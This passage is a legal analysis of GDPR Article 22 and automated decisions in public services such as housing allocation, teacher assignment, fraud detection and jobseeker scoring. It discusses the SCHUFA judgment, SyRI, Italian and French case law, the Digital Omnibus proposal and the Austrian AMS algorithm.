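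The Court read the article this broadly mainly to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal. It therefore declined to treat the score as a merely preparatory act.

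The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This settled an old dispute over whether a "right not to be subject" to a decision means that the person has to object before anything becomes unlawful. Scoring of this kind is unlawful from the start unless one of the exceptions applies, and a national law that authorises it must meet conditions of its own. A city therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that no one complained, which matters a great deal in public allocation because most applicants have never heard of the algorithm.

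In *SCHUFA*, the Court expressly noted that three parties were involved. Part of its reasoning does not apply to a city that runs its own model, because the office that refuses the flat can also find out how the score was produced. But circumvention is still a danger, because a department can split the work between a computer and a clerk just as two companies can. National courts seem willing to extend the test, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it in December 2023 to the employment service's score for jobseekers. If a national agency scores people and municipalities act on the result, the situation is almost the same as OQ's.

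### The four designs

Suppose a city's software ranks 500 applicants for 40 flats. If an officer sends offers to the top 40 without reading their files, the software has decided all 500 cases. If she reads the files of the top 80 and chooses 40 of them, she decides those 80 cases, but the software alone still decides the other 420. The city cannot call the procedure human-led just because a human made every offer.

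Systems that sort people into categories vary more. In a hospital, the triage nurse normally sees the patient and can raise the urgency class that the software suggests, which is a very clear case of meaningful human involvement. If an employment office's software puts a jobseeker in a category without access to training and her adviser cannot move her, the categorisation is a solely automated decision, even if the adviser later meets her and helps her within that category.

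A matching system is the hardest to bring under real human control. In the example of Anna and Ben, giving Anna the flat means taking it away from Ben. An officer can weigh that up for two people, but with two thousand, changing one placement may set off a chain of others. Staff will therefore tend to approve the whole assignment or run it again with different settings, and either way nobody has considered Anna's circumstances. The optimiser computes the assignments jointly, but each person still receives a decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers, treating it as automated decision-making under Article 22.

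Software that selects people for checks usually does so without human involvement, so there is seldom doubt that the selection is solely automated. It is harder to tell whether being selected affects a person enough for Article 22 to apply.

### A caseworker who nearly always follows the score

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of help. Counsellors could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

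Such a low rate is suspicious but not conclusive, since counsellors may agree with a program because it is good or because they have stopped checking it. The overall rate of agreement can also mislead. Suppose a model marks 50 of 1,000 claimants as unsuitable for a training grant, and caseworkers overturn 25 of those decisions and otherwise follow the model. They agree with it in 97.5 per cent of cases, but a bad score leads to refusal only half the time. In another office, the model marks 200 of 1,000 as unsuitable, and caseworkers refuse all 200 plus 100 people whom the model had rated well. They agree with the model in only 90 per cent of cases, but a bad score always leads to refusal. The finding in *SCHUFA* was about what happens after a low score, so the second office is much closer to it, although its staff disagree with the model four times as often.

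The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An office could measure its caseworkers' reliance by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the score. If they depart from the model in one case in ten when they haven't seen the score, but in only one in two hundred when they have, they are deferring to the score in most of the cases they would otherwise have decided differently.

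### A filter early in the procedure

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines procedures that alternate between automated and human stages. It points out that human input can be adequate in general but missing for some of the people affected, as it was for the 420 housing applicants whose files nobody read. If the first stage is automated, it can also rule out outcomes that the human at the end might have chosen.

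*SCHUFA* makes the first of these problems easier to resolve. No later stage exists for a person the filter removes, so it would be odd to call the filter preparatory. It decides her case, and Article 22 applies to her if the resource is important enough. The people who pass the filter may get a human decision in the same procedure. Having staff review a sample of the rejected files is good quality control, but it doesn't change the status of the files they don't read.

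Software that only ranks files is often less of a concern, provided that staff get through all of them. But if they work down the list until the budget runs out, the ranking determines the outcome for everyone below that point.

### Selection for a check that may lead to nothing

Article 22 may apply to selecting a person for a fraud check, although there are reasons to think it does not. A person who is selected has not lost anything yet, and an inspector who finds nothing wrong will close the file. If the inspector does find something, her conclusion rests on the evidence she gathered, not on the score.

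Recital 71 suggests that automated fraud monitoring can fall within Article 22, because it provides for laws authorising such monitoring, which would be unnecessary if monitoring always fell outside the article. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court accepted that a risk report was not in itself aimed at any legal effect, but found that it significantly affected the private life of the person concerned. It struck down the legislation under the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention and left open whether the system met Article 22's precise terms.

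Binns and Veale ask whether significance should depend on a decision's potential effects or its actual ones. Potential effects seem the better answer, because the authority needs a legal basis before it runs the software. If the software selects a thousand people, nine hundred may never hear about it, but the authority cannot know in advance which nine hundred.

Even so, some checks affect the claimant more than others. If an inspector spends ten minutes comparing two databases and the claimant never notices, the effect is probably too slight. An unannounced home visit is probably enough, and suspending payments during the inquiry almost certainly is. The guidelines count discrimination among the significant effects, so a model that keeps selecting people of one ethnic origin is more likely to fall under Article 22 than one that spreads its checks evenly. This is slightly circular, because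 the discrimination that the safeguards should prevent is then part of the reason they apply.

### Whether the test leaves out too much

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) warned that the word "solely" creates a loophole for any procedure with some human involvement. Legislators chose this narrow wording, dropping "predominantly" from the European Parliament's 2014 proposal to cover profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. Since public bodies commonly present their algorithms as decision support, critics worry that Article 22 does not cover most of the systems that matter.

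In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) criticizes the reliance on human oversight itself. He surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security while shifting blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. If he is right, adding a caseworker can stop a decision from counting as solely automated without changing much for the applicant.

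Defenders of the narrow wording can reply that *SCHUFA* has closed part of the loophole. Genicot expects the judgment to matter wherever one body, private or public, uses a score that another has produced. They can add that hardly any official now works without a computer's calculation, so a rule against "predominantly" automated decisions might require a special law for a large part of public administration. Equality law and the GDPR's general duties also apply to decision support even where Article 22 does not.

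This last reply is convincing on the prohibition of discrimination but weaker on the means of discovering it, because the right to contest the decision before a human and the clearest right to information about the system's logic both depend on Article 22. On balance, the critics have identified a real gap, though a smaller one than they could have claimed before 2023.

Under *SCHUFA*, Genicot observes, the same score may be a decision when one bank relies on it alone but not when another treats it as one factor among several. This creates a practical problem, because the scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and points to an American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives consumers access to their scores regardless of later use. A city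 that uses its own model at least knows what the score is for. But caseworkers may rely on a model more as they get used to it, so a system that was outside Article 22 at first can later fall under it even if the software stays the same.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's version of Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the EU reproduced in its February draft, no longer mentions a right. Under this version, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

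AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would make automated decisions about individuals easier. For contracts this is clearly true. Under the 2018 guidelines, an automated decision is unnecessary if the same goal can be reached less intrusively, but under the Commission's text a controller would no longer have to show that its staff could not have made the decision. The effect of removing the word "right" is harder to assess. "Only where" still expresses a prohibition, arguably more clearly than the present wording, but a person who wants to enforce the rule is better placed if the law calls it her right.

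The Commission's proposal would hardly change most public allocation, because it leaves the exception for decisions authorised by law as it is. It would mainly affect municipal landlords whose procedure ends in a lease, since they could try to rely on the contract exception. The proposal also keeps the word "solely", so it does not change the rules for decision support.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package. Later that month the first Council draft left out the change to Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still called for rejecting the whole package.

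The removal did not last. In a note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council presidency announced a new version of Article 22 at the request of several governments. The presidency had also taken the joint opinion into account in preparing the draft. The new version was meant to keep both the prohibition with limited exceptions and the form of an individual right, and a recital would keep the Commission's clarification about contracts. A presidency note from June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include Article 22 in its list of the draft's simplifications of the GDPR, so the presidency apparently regarded the change as minor.

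The draft mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again appears to give people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026) reports that the governments were due to approve a position at the end of June, but Germany and seven others asked for more time. They reached agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The June draft is the best guide to the mandate's wording on Article 22, but that wording may have changed during the four further months of negotiation.

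The Parliament has yet to settle its position, and its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, and only then can the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a final text. A public body planning a system now has to design it for the present Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* test.

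## What a public body needs before it may automate an allocation

Under Article 22(2), a public body may make solely automated decisions only on the basis of a contract, explicit consent or authorisation by law. In practice, it nearly always needs authorisation by law.

### Why contract and consent seldom help

Most public allocation involves no contract. A claimant receives housing benefit because a statute entitles her to it, and a hospital assigns a patient an urgency class because it has a duty to treat him. A municipal landlord does sign leases, but the contract exception in Article 22 covers only decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. A city whose staff have chosen tenants for fifty years will find it hard to show that it now needs software to do so, although a sharp rise in applications might help its case.

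Consent must be free, and under Recital 43 of the GDPR it is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, in particular where the controller is a public authority. A homeless family that has to accept automated ranking to stay on the waiting list has no real choice. The city could let officials run a second procedure for people who refuse, but both procedures would have to allocate the same flats. This hardly works with an optimiser, because if Ben refuses, an official has to place him by hand, and the flat she gives him is no longer available to Anna, who consented. Consent is useless for fraud checks, since the people an authority most wants to check would refuse.

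### What the authorising law must contain

Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that authorises the automated decision and lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person. Recital 71 refers to decisions that a law has "expressly authorised". A statute that only requires a city to keep a waiting list is therefore probably not enough, because it authorises the allocation but not its automation. Under Recital 41, the law can be an instrument other than an act of parliament if it is clear, precise and foreseeable in its application, unless the national constitution requires more.

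Article 22(3) requires controllers that rely on contract or consent to provide at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislator must write the safeguards, and Article 22(2)(b) does not list any. From that text alone, a parliament might have thought that a yearly audit was enough.

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely removed this difference by holding that the measures in an authorising law must include "at least" the same three rights. The law must also impose duties on the controller that Article 22(3) does not mention, including duties to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, and to secure personal data in a way that prevents discriminatory effects.

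These duties all come from recital 71, but they are binding here because the Court used them to interpret the "suitable measures" in Article 22(2)(b). A rejected applicant can therefore argue that the authorising law lacks a required safeguard, so the exception fails and the decision about her was prohibited from the start. This is a much stronger argument than the recital alone would give her. The Court accepted the same logic for SCHUFA, reasoning that the company would automatically breach Article 22(1) if the German provision on scoring were incompatible with EU law.

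The passage is part of the Court's guidance to the Wiesbaden court, but the judgment's formal answer covers only what counts as a "decision". The passage mentions discriminatory effects without listing any grounds, and a legislator would be unwise to copy the recital's list, since the Charter also protects sex and age. "Prevent" can hardly mean that every group must get equal results, because EU equality law allows a disadvantage that has an objective justification. The Court also did not repeat the recital's sentence that such measures should not concern a child. Under the 2018 guidelines, that sentence is not an absolute ban, so a law on school places remains possible, though it would need a strong reason for automating and safeguards that suit children.

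Paragraph 31 of the German federal data protection act permits scoring only if the method is scientifically recognised, the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction, and addresses are not the only data used. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this provision because it regulates the use of a score but not its production. The provision meets the Court of Justice's requirement for statistical procedures fairly well, and its rule on addresses gives some protection against the use of postcodes as a proxy for ethnic origin. But it contains no general duty to prevent discriminatory effects and none of the three rights. The Court of Justice left the final assessment to the Wiesbaden court.

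An authorising law cannot set aside the rest of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that the processing must also respect the principles in Article 5, such as accuracy and data minimisation, and have a legal basis under Article 6. Public bodies are better placed than credit agencies to meet the legal-basis requirement. Member states may not add rules on consent, contracts or legitimate interests, the bases that a company like SCHUFA would rely on, but Article 6(3) lets them legislate for legal obligations and public tasks. One well-drafted housing law can therefore supply both the legal basis for the processing and the authorisation for the automated decision.

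The table sets the Court's list beside invented provisions for such a law.

| Measure required by *SCHUFA* | Possible provision in a housing law |
|---|---|
| Appropriate statistical procedures | Before first use and after every change, the agency tests the score on recent cases that its developers have not used |
| Fewer errors and corrected data | Applicants see the data held about them and can correct them before the ranking |
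| Prevention of discriminatory effects | The agency compares results between groups every year, publishes the comparison and drops any criterion whose unequal effect it cannot justify |
| Human intervention | On request, an official with the power to change the ranking reviews the case |
| Expressing a view and challenging the decision | The applicant can submit reasons and evidence, and if she succeeds she gets the next suitable flat |

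The last provision matters because a right of challenge would be of little use if it didn't account for the scarcity of the resource. A bank that wrongly refused a loan can still grant it a month later, but a city can't give an applicant a flat where another family already lives.

The judgment does not specify how detailed the law must be. A parliament could impose every required duty in a single sentence by copying the recital into a statute. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and France had dealt with parts of this problem before *SCHUFA*, and their rulings suggest what such a sentence would leave out.

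### Italy: the teacher assignments

In 2015 Italy hired many teachers under an extraordinary national plan, and the education ministry used software to assign them to posts. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), a study of court rulings on automated decisions, cites a newspaper estimate that errors in the later transfers affected at least 10,000 teachers.

The first group of teachers whose case reached the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, had asked for posts in upper secondary schools. The software assigned them to lower secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and provinces far from home. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the same plan, colleagues with lower scores received posts near home in the subjects they wanted. The statute required the ministry to consider provinces in each teacher's order of preference.

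The teachers won in April 2019, in the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019). The judges thought the state should encourage automation for standardised procedures with many applications, verifiable data and no discretion. But they regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, subject to the same principles as any other. A public body must therefore be able to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it uses. It must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand. Because a computer has no discretion, the rule has to provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, even the most unlikely. Nobody could explain how the software had assigned the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure invalid. The results also seemed to contradict the statute's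 rule on preferences.

A second case concerned the 2016 transfers, in which teachers again ended up in distant provinces although the ones they had chosen had vacancies. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) dismissed the ministry's appeal and this time drew three principles from European law. Knowability gives everyone a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Non-exclusivity requires a human contribution that can check, confirm or reject the computer's result. The court took the third principle, algorithmic non-discrimination, from recital 71. An algorithm must not discriminate even if it is understandable and is not the only reason for the decision, and the controller should correct the input data to prevent discriminatory results.

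In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice attached the duty to laws that authorise solely automated decisions. The Italian principle also covers an algorithm that only supports an official, but its legal basis is weaker because the Consiglio di Stato took it directly from a recital, without a binding provision to interpret.

The principle also did not affect the outcome of the case. The ministry lost because it assumed that what the software did was lawful, instead of proving this and explaining it in technical terms. The court did find unequal treatment, but this came from the transfer rules, which tied special-needs teachers to their type of post for five years and so excluded them from the transfers. The rules would have been just as unfair if the transfers had been processed on paper. Biber relates a report by the organisation AlgorithmWatch that the system forced some teachers with autistic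 children to move from Calabria to Tuscany. Such cases might have tested the principle better, because indirect discrimination connected with disability would at least be arguable, but neither judgment discusses them.

The December ruling is a poor guide to Article 22(2)(b) because the court presented human involvement as a general requirement and did not address the exceptions or ask which law had authorised the automated transfers. *Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, a later Italian article on recruitment by algorithm, argues that a law providing for the automated procedure can permit it if there are suitable measures, and that transparency has a special role among them.

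Courts and legislators also disagree about which decisions a law may hand over to software. Between the two rulings, in September 2019, the administrative court of Lazio held that software may play only an auxiliary role and warned of an Orwellian future. Biber attributes the view that algorithms should only support public decisions to both Italian courts, but only the Lazio court held it. In December, the Consiglio di Stato rejected the Orwellian comparison and saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. Germany, as Biber notes, excludes automated systems from administrative acts that require discretion. The German approach has the advantage that a legislator must settle the criteria before anyone automates them. The Consiglio di Stato's approach suits predictive models better, but relies more on judges to find out afterwards what the model did.

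### The Netherlands: SyRI

Unlike the Italian software, the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI had its own detailed law. The law restricted which authorities could take part, listed 17 categories of data, set retention periods and imposed confidentiality. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that benefit fraud cost enough to justify legislation of this kind, but found that the law failed to strike the fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

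The court objected mainly to SyRI's opacity. The State told the court that SyRI gave points for each risk indicator, more for the less probable ones, and produced a potential hit when the total reached a threshold. It kept the indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. The legislation did not disclose the indicators, the type of algorithm the model used or how it had been validated. The judges could not check the State's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree. A risk report could sit in a register for two years without the person's knowledge, and someone who did learn of it would hardly know how to defend herself. Analysts removed false positives by hand, but the court found this safeguard insufficient because the way they made the final selection was not public either.

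The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The Hague District Court said this was not necessarily unlawful, but that given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles, the system might unintentionally make connections based on bias, for example about low socio-economic status or an immigration background. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated. But the legislation gave the judges, and anyone else outside the system, no way to tell whether the State had neutralised this risk, and the court counted it against the legislation.

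That reasoning shows why a statute that merely copies recital 71 is weak. Even if SyRI's legislation had forbidden discriminatory effects, the court could not have checked whether the authorities complied. The court also criticised the lack of independent review. Each authority decided whether a project needed that authority's data, but no outsider assessed the combined files before a project began. The State had carried out one impact assessment, before the GDPR took effect, and none for the individual projects.

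The court did not rule on the State's argument that SyRI fell within the exceptions to Article 22 and that the law had sufficient safeguards, so the judgment is not a precedent on Article 22(2)(b). Still, it is hard to imagine that a law too opaque to be proportionate under Article 8 of the Convention could contain "suitable measures" under the GDPR, especially as the court read Article 8 in light of the GDPR's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation.

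The Hague District Court's SyRI ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. The court set aside the provisions on SyRI but left in place the more general one that lets authorities exchange data to combat fraud. It neither ordered the State to publish its risk models nor condemned risk profiles in general. It also distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had compared a limited set of data using objectively justified profiles. According to Privacy First, one of the claimant organisations, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

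### France: a general permission with conditions

A 2018 amendment to France's data protection act lets any public body base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, whatever the subject, if it meets certain conditions. Opponents challenged the amendment before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that can review French statutes before they come into force. They argued that officials would give up their judgement of individual cases, and that self-learning algorithms would change their own rules until the administration no longer knew which ones it was applying.

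The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the amendment in June 2018, reasoning that the law allows an algorithm to apply only rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance. The administration still needs a legal basis for each decision and must apply the law in force. A French city that automates its housing list therefore needs both the general permission to automate and the ordinary housing law that determines who has priority.

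The Conseil constitutionnel reviewed three conditions. The first, transparency, requires the decision to state that it rests on an algorithm and lets the person ask for the main features of how it works. If the administration cannot disclose these without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis of a decision. In the SyRI case, the State argued that secrecy kept people from gaming the system. Under this rule, that defence would probably lead to a ban on such use.

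The decision must also be open to an administrative appeal, and the officials who hear the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. This satisfies the requirement of human intervention fairly well, though only after the decision has been made. The remaining condition bars the processing of sensitive data, which is stricter than Article 22(4).

The controller must also have mastery of the algorithm and its development, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil concluded from this that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation. This does not rule out all machine learning. A model that an agency trains once, tests and then freezes does not revise its own rules, and arguably neither does one that the agency retrains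 every year and validates before use. But the agency must still be able to explain the result, which may exclude more models than the limit on self-revision does. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale had almost the same wording on explanation as the final law, and its explanatory note gave deep learning as an example of what the duty would rule out.

French transparency rules also apply more widely than Article 22. According to *France* (2026), a survey of the country's rules, algorithms have counted as administrative documents since a 2016 law. In principle, anyone can request the rules behind an algorithm used for individual decisions. A French public report published by Vie publique adds that the 2016 obligations apply even if the algorithm only helps an official decide, and even if it processes no personal data.

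The French conditions are weaker on discrimination. Excluding sensitive data stops a housing agency from entering an applicant's ethnic origin, but not from using a postcode that reveals much the same thing. None of the conditions the Conseil examined requires the controller to use sound statistical procedures or look for discriminatory effects. The Conseil found the guarantees appropriate in 2018, more than five years before *SCHUFA*. Under the later judgment, the law seems incomplete unless a court counts duties from other legislation as part of it.

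### Whether a general enabling law is enough

One objection to the French model is that a general law satisfies Article 22(2)(b) in form but not in substance. Parliament votes once on automation in general, and any authority can then automate any decision without a public debate about that use, such as whether software should rank homeless families. Nobody assesses the risk of discrimination in a particular use before the law permits it, although that risk differs greatly between a benefit calculator and a model that predicts fraud.

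The Netherlands is an even clearer example. As adopted in 2018, Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lifted the prohibition for automated decisions that were necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, provided they did not rest on profiling. It let the controller choose the suitable measures. That is difficult to reconcile with Article 22(2)(b), which requires the law itself to lay them down, and *SCHUFA* has made it more difficult. Dutch administrative law already lets people object to a decision and have an official reconsider it. This covers the right of challenge, but not the statistical duties or the prevention of discriminatory effects.

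There are still good arguments for general laws. Small municipalities cannot wait for a statute on every program, and a statute that describes a particular model in detail will be out of date within a few years. Uniform conditions also protect people in areas that get little attention from parliament. A specific law does not guarantee quality either, since the legislation behind SyRI failed in court.

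The Italian teachers' first case suggests a better dividing line, which is how closely sectoral law fixes the allocation criteria. The statute there set out how teachers' preferences should determine their posts, so the judges could check the results against the rule and see that something had gone wrong. When the law is that specific, a general permission to automate adds little risk, provided that the permission contains the safeguards from *SCHUFA*. An example is a program that applies an income limit to housing benefit.

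A predictive model is different because the statute usually states only the aim, such as finding fraud or helping those least likely to find work, and the model derives the criteria from data. Applicants and judges then have no legal rule to check the result against. A general enabling clause for such a system appears to comply only in form. The legislator should at least specify the outcome that the model may predict, the kinds of data it may use, who must test it for unequal effects before it starts, and who outside the agency gets to see the results. Buchheister (2025), in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, considers Article 22 "rather insufficient" against discrimination, mainly because it is limited to solely automated decisions. A national legislator can reduce that problem by applying the same testing duties to models that only advise an official.

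## When the algorithm uses a protected characteristic

Even when a law authorises an automated allocation, Article 22(4) sets an extra condition for using special category data from an applicant's file. The condition does not cover some of the characteristics that matter most in equality law, including sex and age.

### The second permission in Article 22(4)

Even when Article 22(2) allows an automated decision, Article 22(4) permits it to be based on special category data only if suitable safeguards are in place and the ground of either explicit consent (Article 9(2)(a)) or substantial public interest (Article 9(2)(g)) applies. The public interest ground requires an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific measures to protect the person.

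Paragraph 4 leaves out eight of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), including the ones public services use most. Hospitals usually process health data under point (h), which covers care and treatment, and benefits offices can rely on point (b), which covers social security law. These exceptions are enough if a doctor or an official makes the decision. A hospital that let software alone assign urgency classes from patients' symptoms would need a law that satisfies point (g), even if it kept its medical records lawfully.

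Consent given to a public authority is rarely free, so point (g) is usually the only option. In a dispute over a score for jobseekers, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), considered how specific such a law must be. It held that the law must clearly describe the public task but need not name the particular processing. It also held that the task must serve a substantial interest, which requires a specific weighing of interests. This standard is fairly generous to public bodies, but it helps them less with solely automated decisions, because Article 22(2)(b) separately requires a law that permits the automated decision itself.

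Article 22(4) restricts what a decision can be "based on". A housing agency that stores a letter mentioning an applicant's religion must comply with Article 9, but it doesn't breach Article 22(4) if the model never uses that information. Using sensitive data to test a system for unequal results raises different questions from using it to decide a case.

### Sex, age and nationality

The Article 9 list and the grounds in the equality directives overlap only in part.

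| Characteristic | Article 9 of the GDPR | EU equality directives |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Listed | Work, social protection, health care, education, housing |
| Religion or belief, sexual orientation | Listed | Work and vocational training |
| Health | Listed | Work and vocational training, if the condition amounts to a disability |
| Political opinion, trade union membership | Listed | No express protection |
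| Sex | Not listed | Work, parts of social security, goods and services |
| Age | Not listed | Work and vocational training |
| Nationality | Not listed | No express protection |

The list covers data about a person's "sex life", but not the entry "female" in a register. Article 22(4) therefore does not stop an authorised system from using sex, age or nationality. The limits on their use come mainly from equality law, but also from the fairness principle in Article 5 of the GDPR and, where *SCHUFA* requires it, the duty to prevent discriminatory effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius's (2018) study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, calls equality law and data protection law the most relevant legal tools against discrimination by AI.

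Nationality has the weakest protection of the three, since the Race Equality Directive leaves it out and other EU rules cover it only partly. Under Regulation 492/2011, for instance, an employment office must give a jobseeker from another member state the same help as the country's own citizens. A Moroccan or Turkish citizen would need a different rule, such as the one on workers with a single residence and work permit.

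Permission to hold a piece of data also doesn't mean an authority may use it for any purpose. The Austrian statute in JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* lists sex, date of birth and nationality among the basic data that the employment service may process when its legal tasks require them. The service needs a date of birth to identify someone or check her pension age, but that doesn't mean it may give her less training because she is 55.

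### The narrow and broad readings

Article 22(4) is also unclear about data that indirectly indicate a sensitive characteristic. Goodman and Flaxman distinguish a minimal and a maximal interpretation. Under the minimal interpretation, the rule covers only explicitly sensitive variables, such as a field for ethnic origin. (They also give finances as an example, but financial data are not on the Article 9 list.) Under the maximal interpretation, it covers every variable that correlates with a sensitive characteristic, so the controller must keep them all out of the algorithm.

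Goodman and Flaxman find problems with both interpretations of the rule. The minimal interpretation, which covers only data that directly records a protected characteristic, makes the rule ineffective because a model without the ethnic-origin field can produce nearly the same results from addresses. The maximal interpretation, which also covers correlated data, is unworkable because almost everything correlates with something sensitive, and the correlations become harder to find as datasets grow. Goodman and Flaxman cite Deloitte consultants who said that consumer purchase histories and similar data could predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical examination. Removing all correlated variables may also make a predictor virtually useless, they write, since a postcode can carry both ethnic information and legitimate information about risk.

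A broad reading of sensitive data would restrict public bodies less than has been argued, because Article 22(4) doesn't ban the use of such data outright. If a postcode counted as data on ethnic origin, a city could still use it under a law that satisfied Article 9(2)(g) and had suitable safeguards. The city would have to obtain a better law and explain why it needs the postcode, but it wouldn't have to delete half of its dataset. A private company that has no such law and depends on explicit consent would find it much harder to comply.

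### What the Court of Justice has said about inferred data

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016, before the Court of Justice ruled on inferred data under the GDPR in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, August 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and the ethics commission would publish much of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. A reader can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing special category data.

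In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied the same approach to visits to websites and apps, such as those aimed at gay users or members of a political party. It added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) concerned customers who ordered pharmacy-only medicines online. The Court held that their orders were health data even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else, because a conclusion about the customer's health only had to hold with a certain degree of probability.

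These judgments rule out the minimal interpretation. An employment office whose model uses church tax payments cannot avoid Article 22(4) by deleting the "religion" field, even if the developers only wanted to predict income more accurately.

It is much less clear whether the Court has adopted the maximal interpretation. In all three cases the data described a fact about a particular person, such as whom he lived with or what she had ordered, from which an observer could draw a conclusion about that person. A correlation across a population may reveal very little about any one member. Suppose 10 per cent of a city's residents belong to an ethnic minority, but 30 per cent do in one district. The postcode triples the probability that an applicant from the district belongs to the minority, but concluding that she does would be wrong 70 per cent of the time. If the share were 95 per cent, the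 postcode would look much more like the medicine order, but the Court has not set a threshold.

The most plausible reading lies between the two, with Article 22(4) covering data that support a reasonably reliable conclusion about the individual. It would cover a request for a Romani interpreter and probably a disabled parking permit, but not residence in a district where the minority share is only somewhat above average. However, a model can combine fifty weak clues into a strong one. If the combination correctly identifies most members of a group, the rule should arguably cover the inference even if no single variable supports it.

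The choice between readings matters less than it did in 2016, because *SCHUFA* requires authorising laws to prevent discriminatory effects whatever data the model uses. It still matters because a system that falls under paragraph 4 also needs a law that passes the substantial public interest test. None of this helps with sex, age or nationality, as an Austrian dispute over a jobseeker score illustrates.

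### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a statistical model of jobseekers' prospects in 2016. Most people called the model, officially named the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), the AMS algorithm. The service tested it from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from January 2021.

According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, the service wanted to concentrate on the jobseekers it could help most. The model was meant to identify these people, who fell between those who would find work without much support and those who had little chance even with it.

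The model calculated each person's probability of working for a certain number of days within a set period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof lists ten inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the service. The model left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing problems, which advisers were supposed to find out about in conversation.

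The service put a jobseeker in the high group if the model gave her at least a 66 per cent chance of 90 days' work within seven months. She went into the low group if a separate calculation gave her less than a 25 per cent chance of 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else went into the middle group. The service focused on placing the high group in work quickly. The middle group could use the full range of support, while the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of it but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* also reports that most support was meant for the middle group. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco state at one point that the high group received larger subsidies, but this contradicts their own account of the system's purpose.

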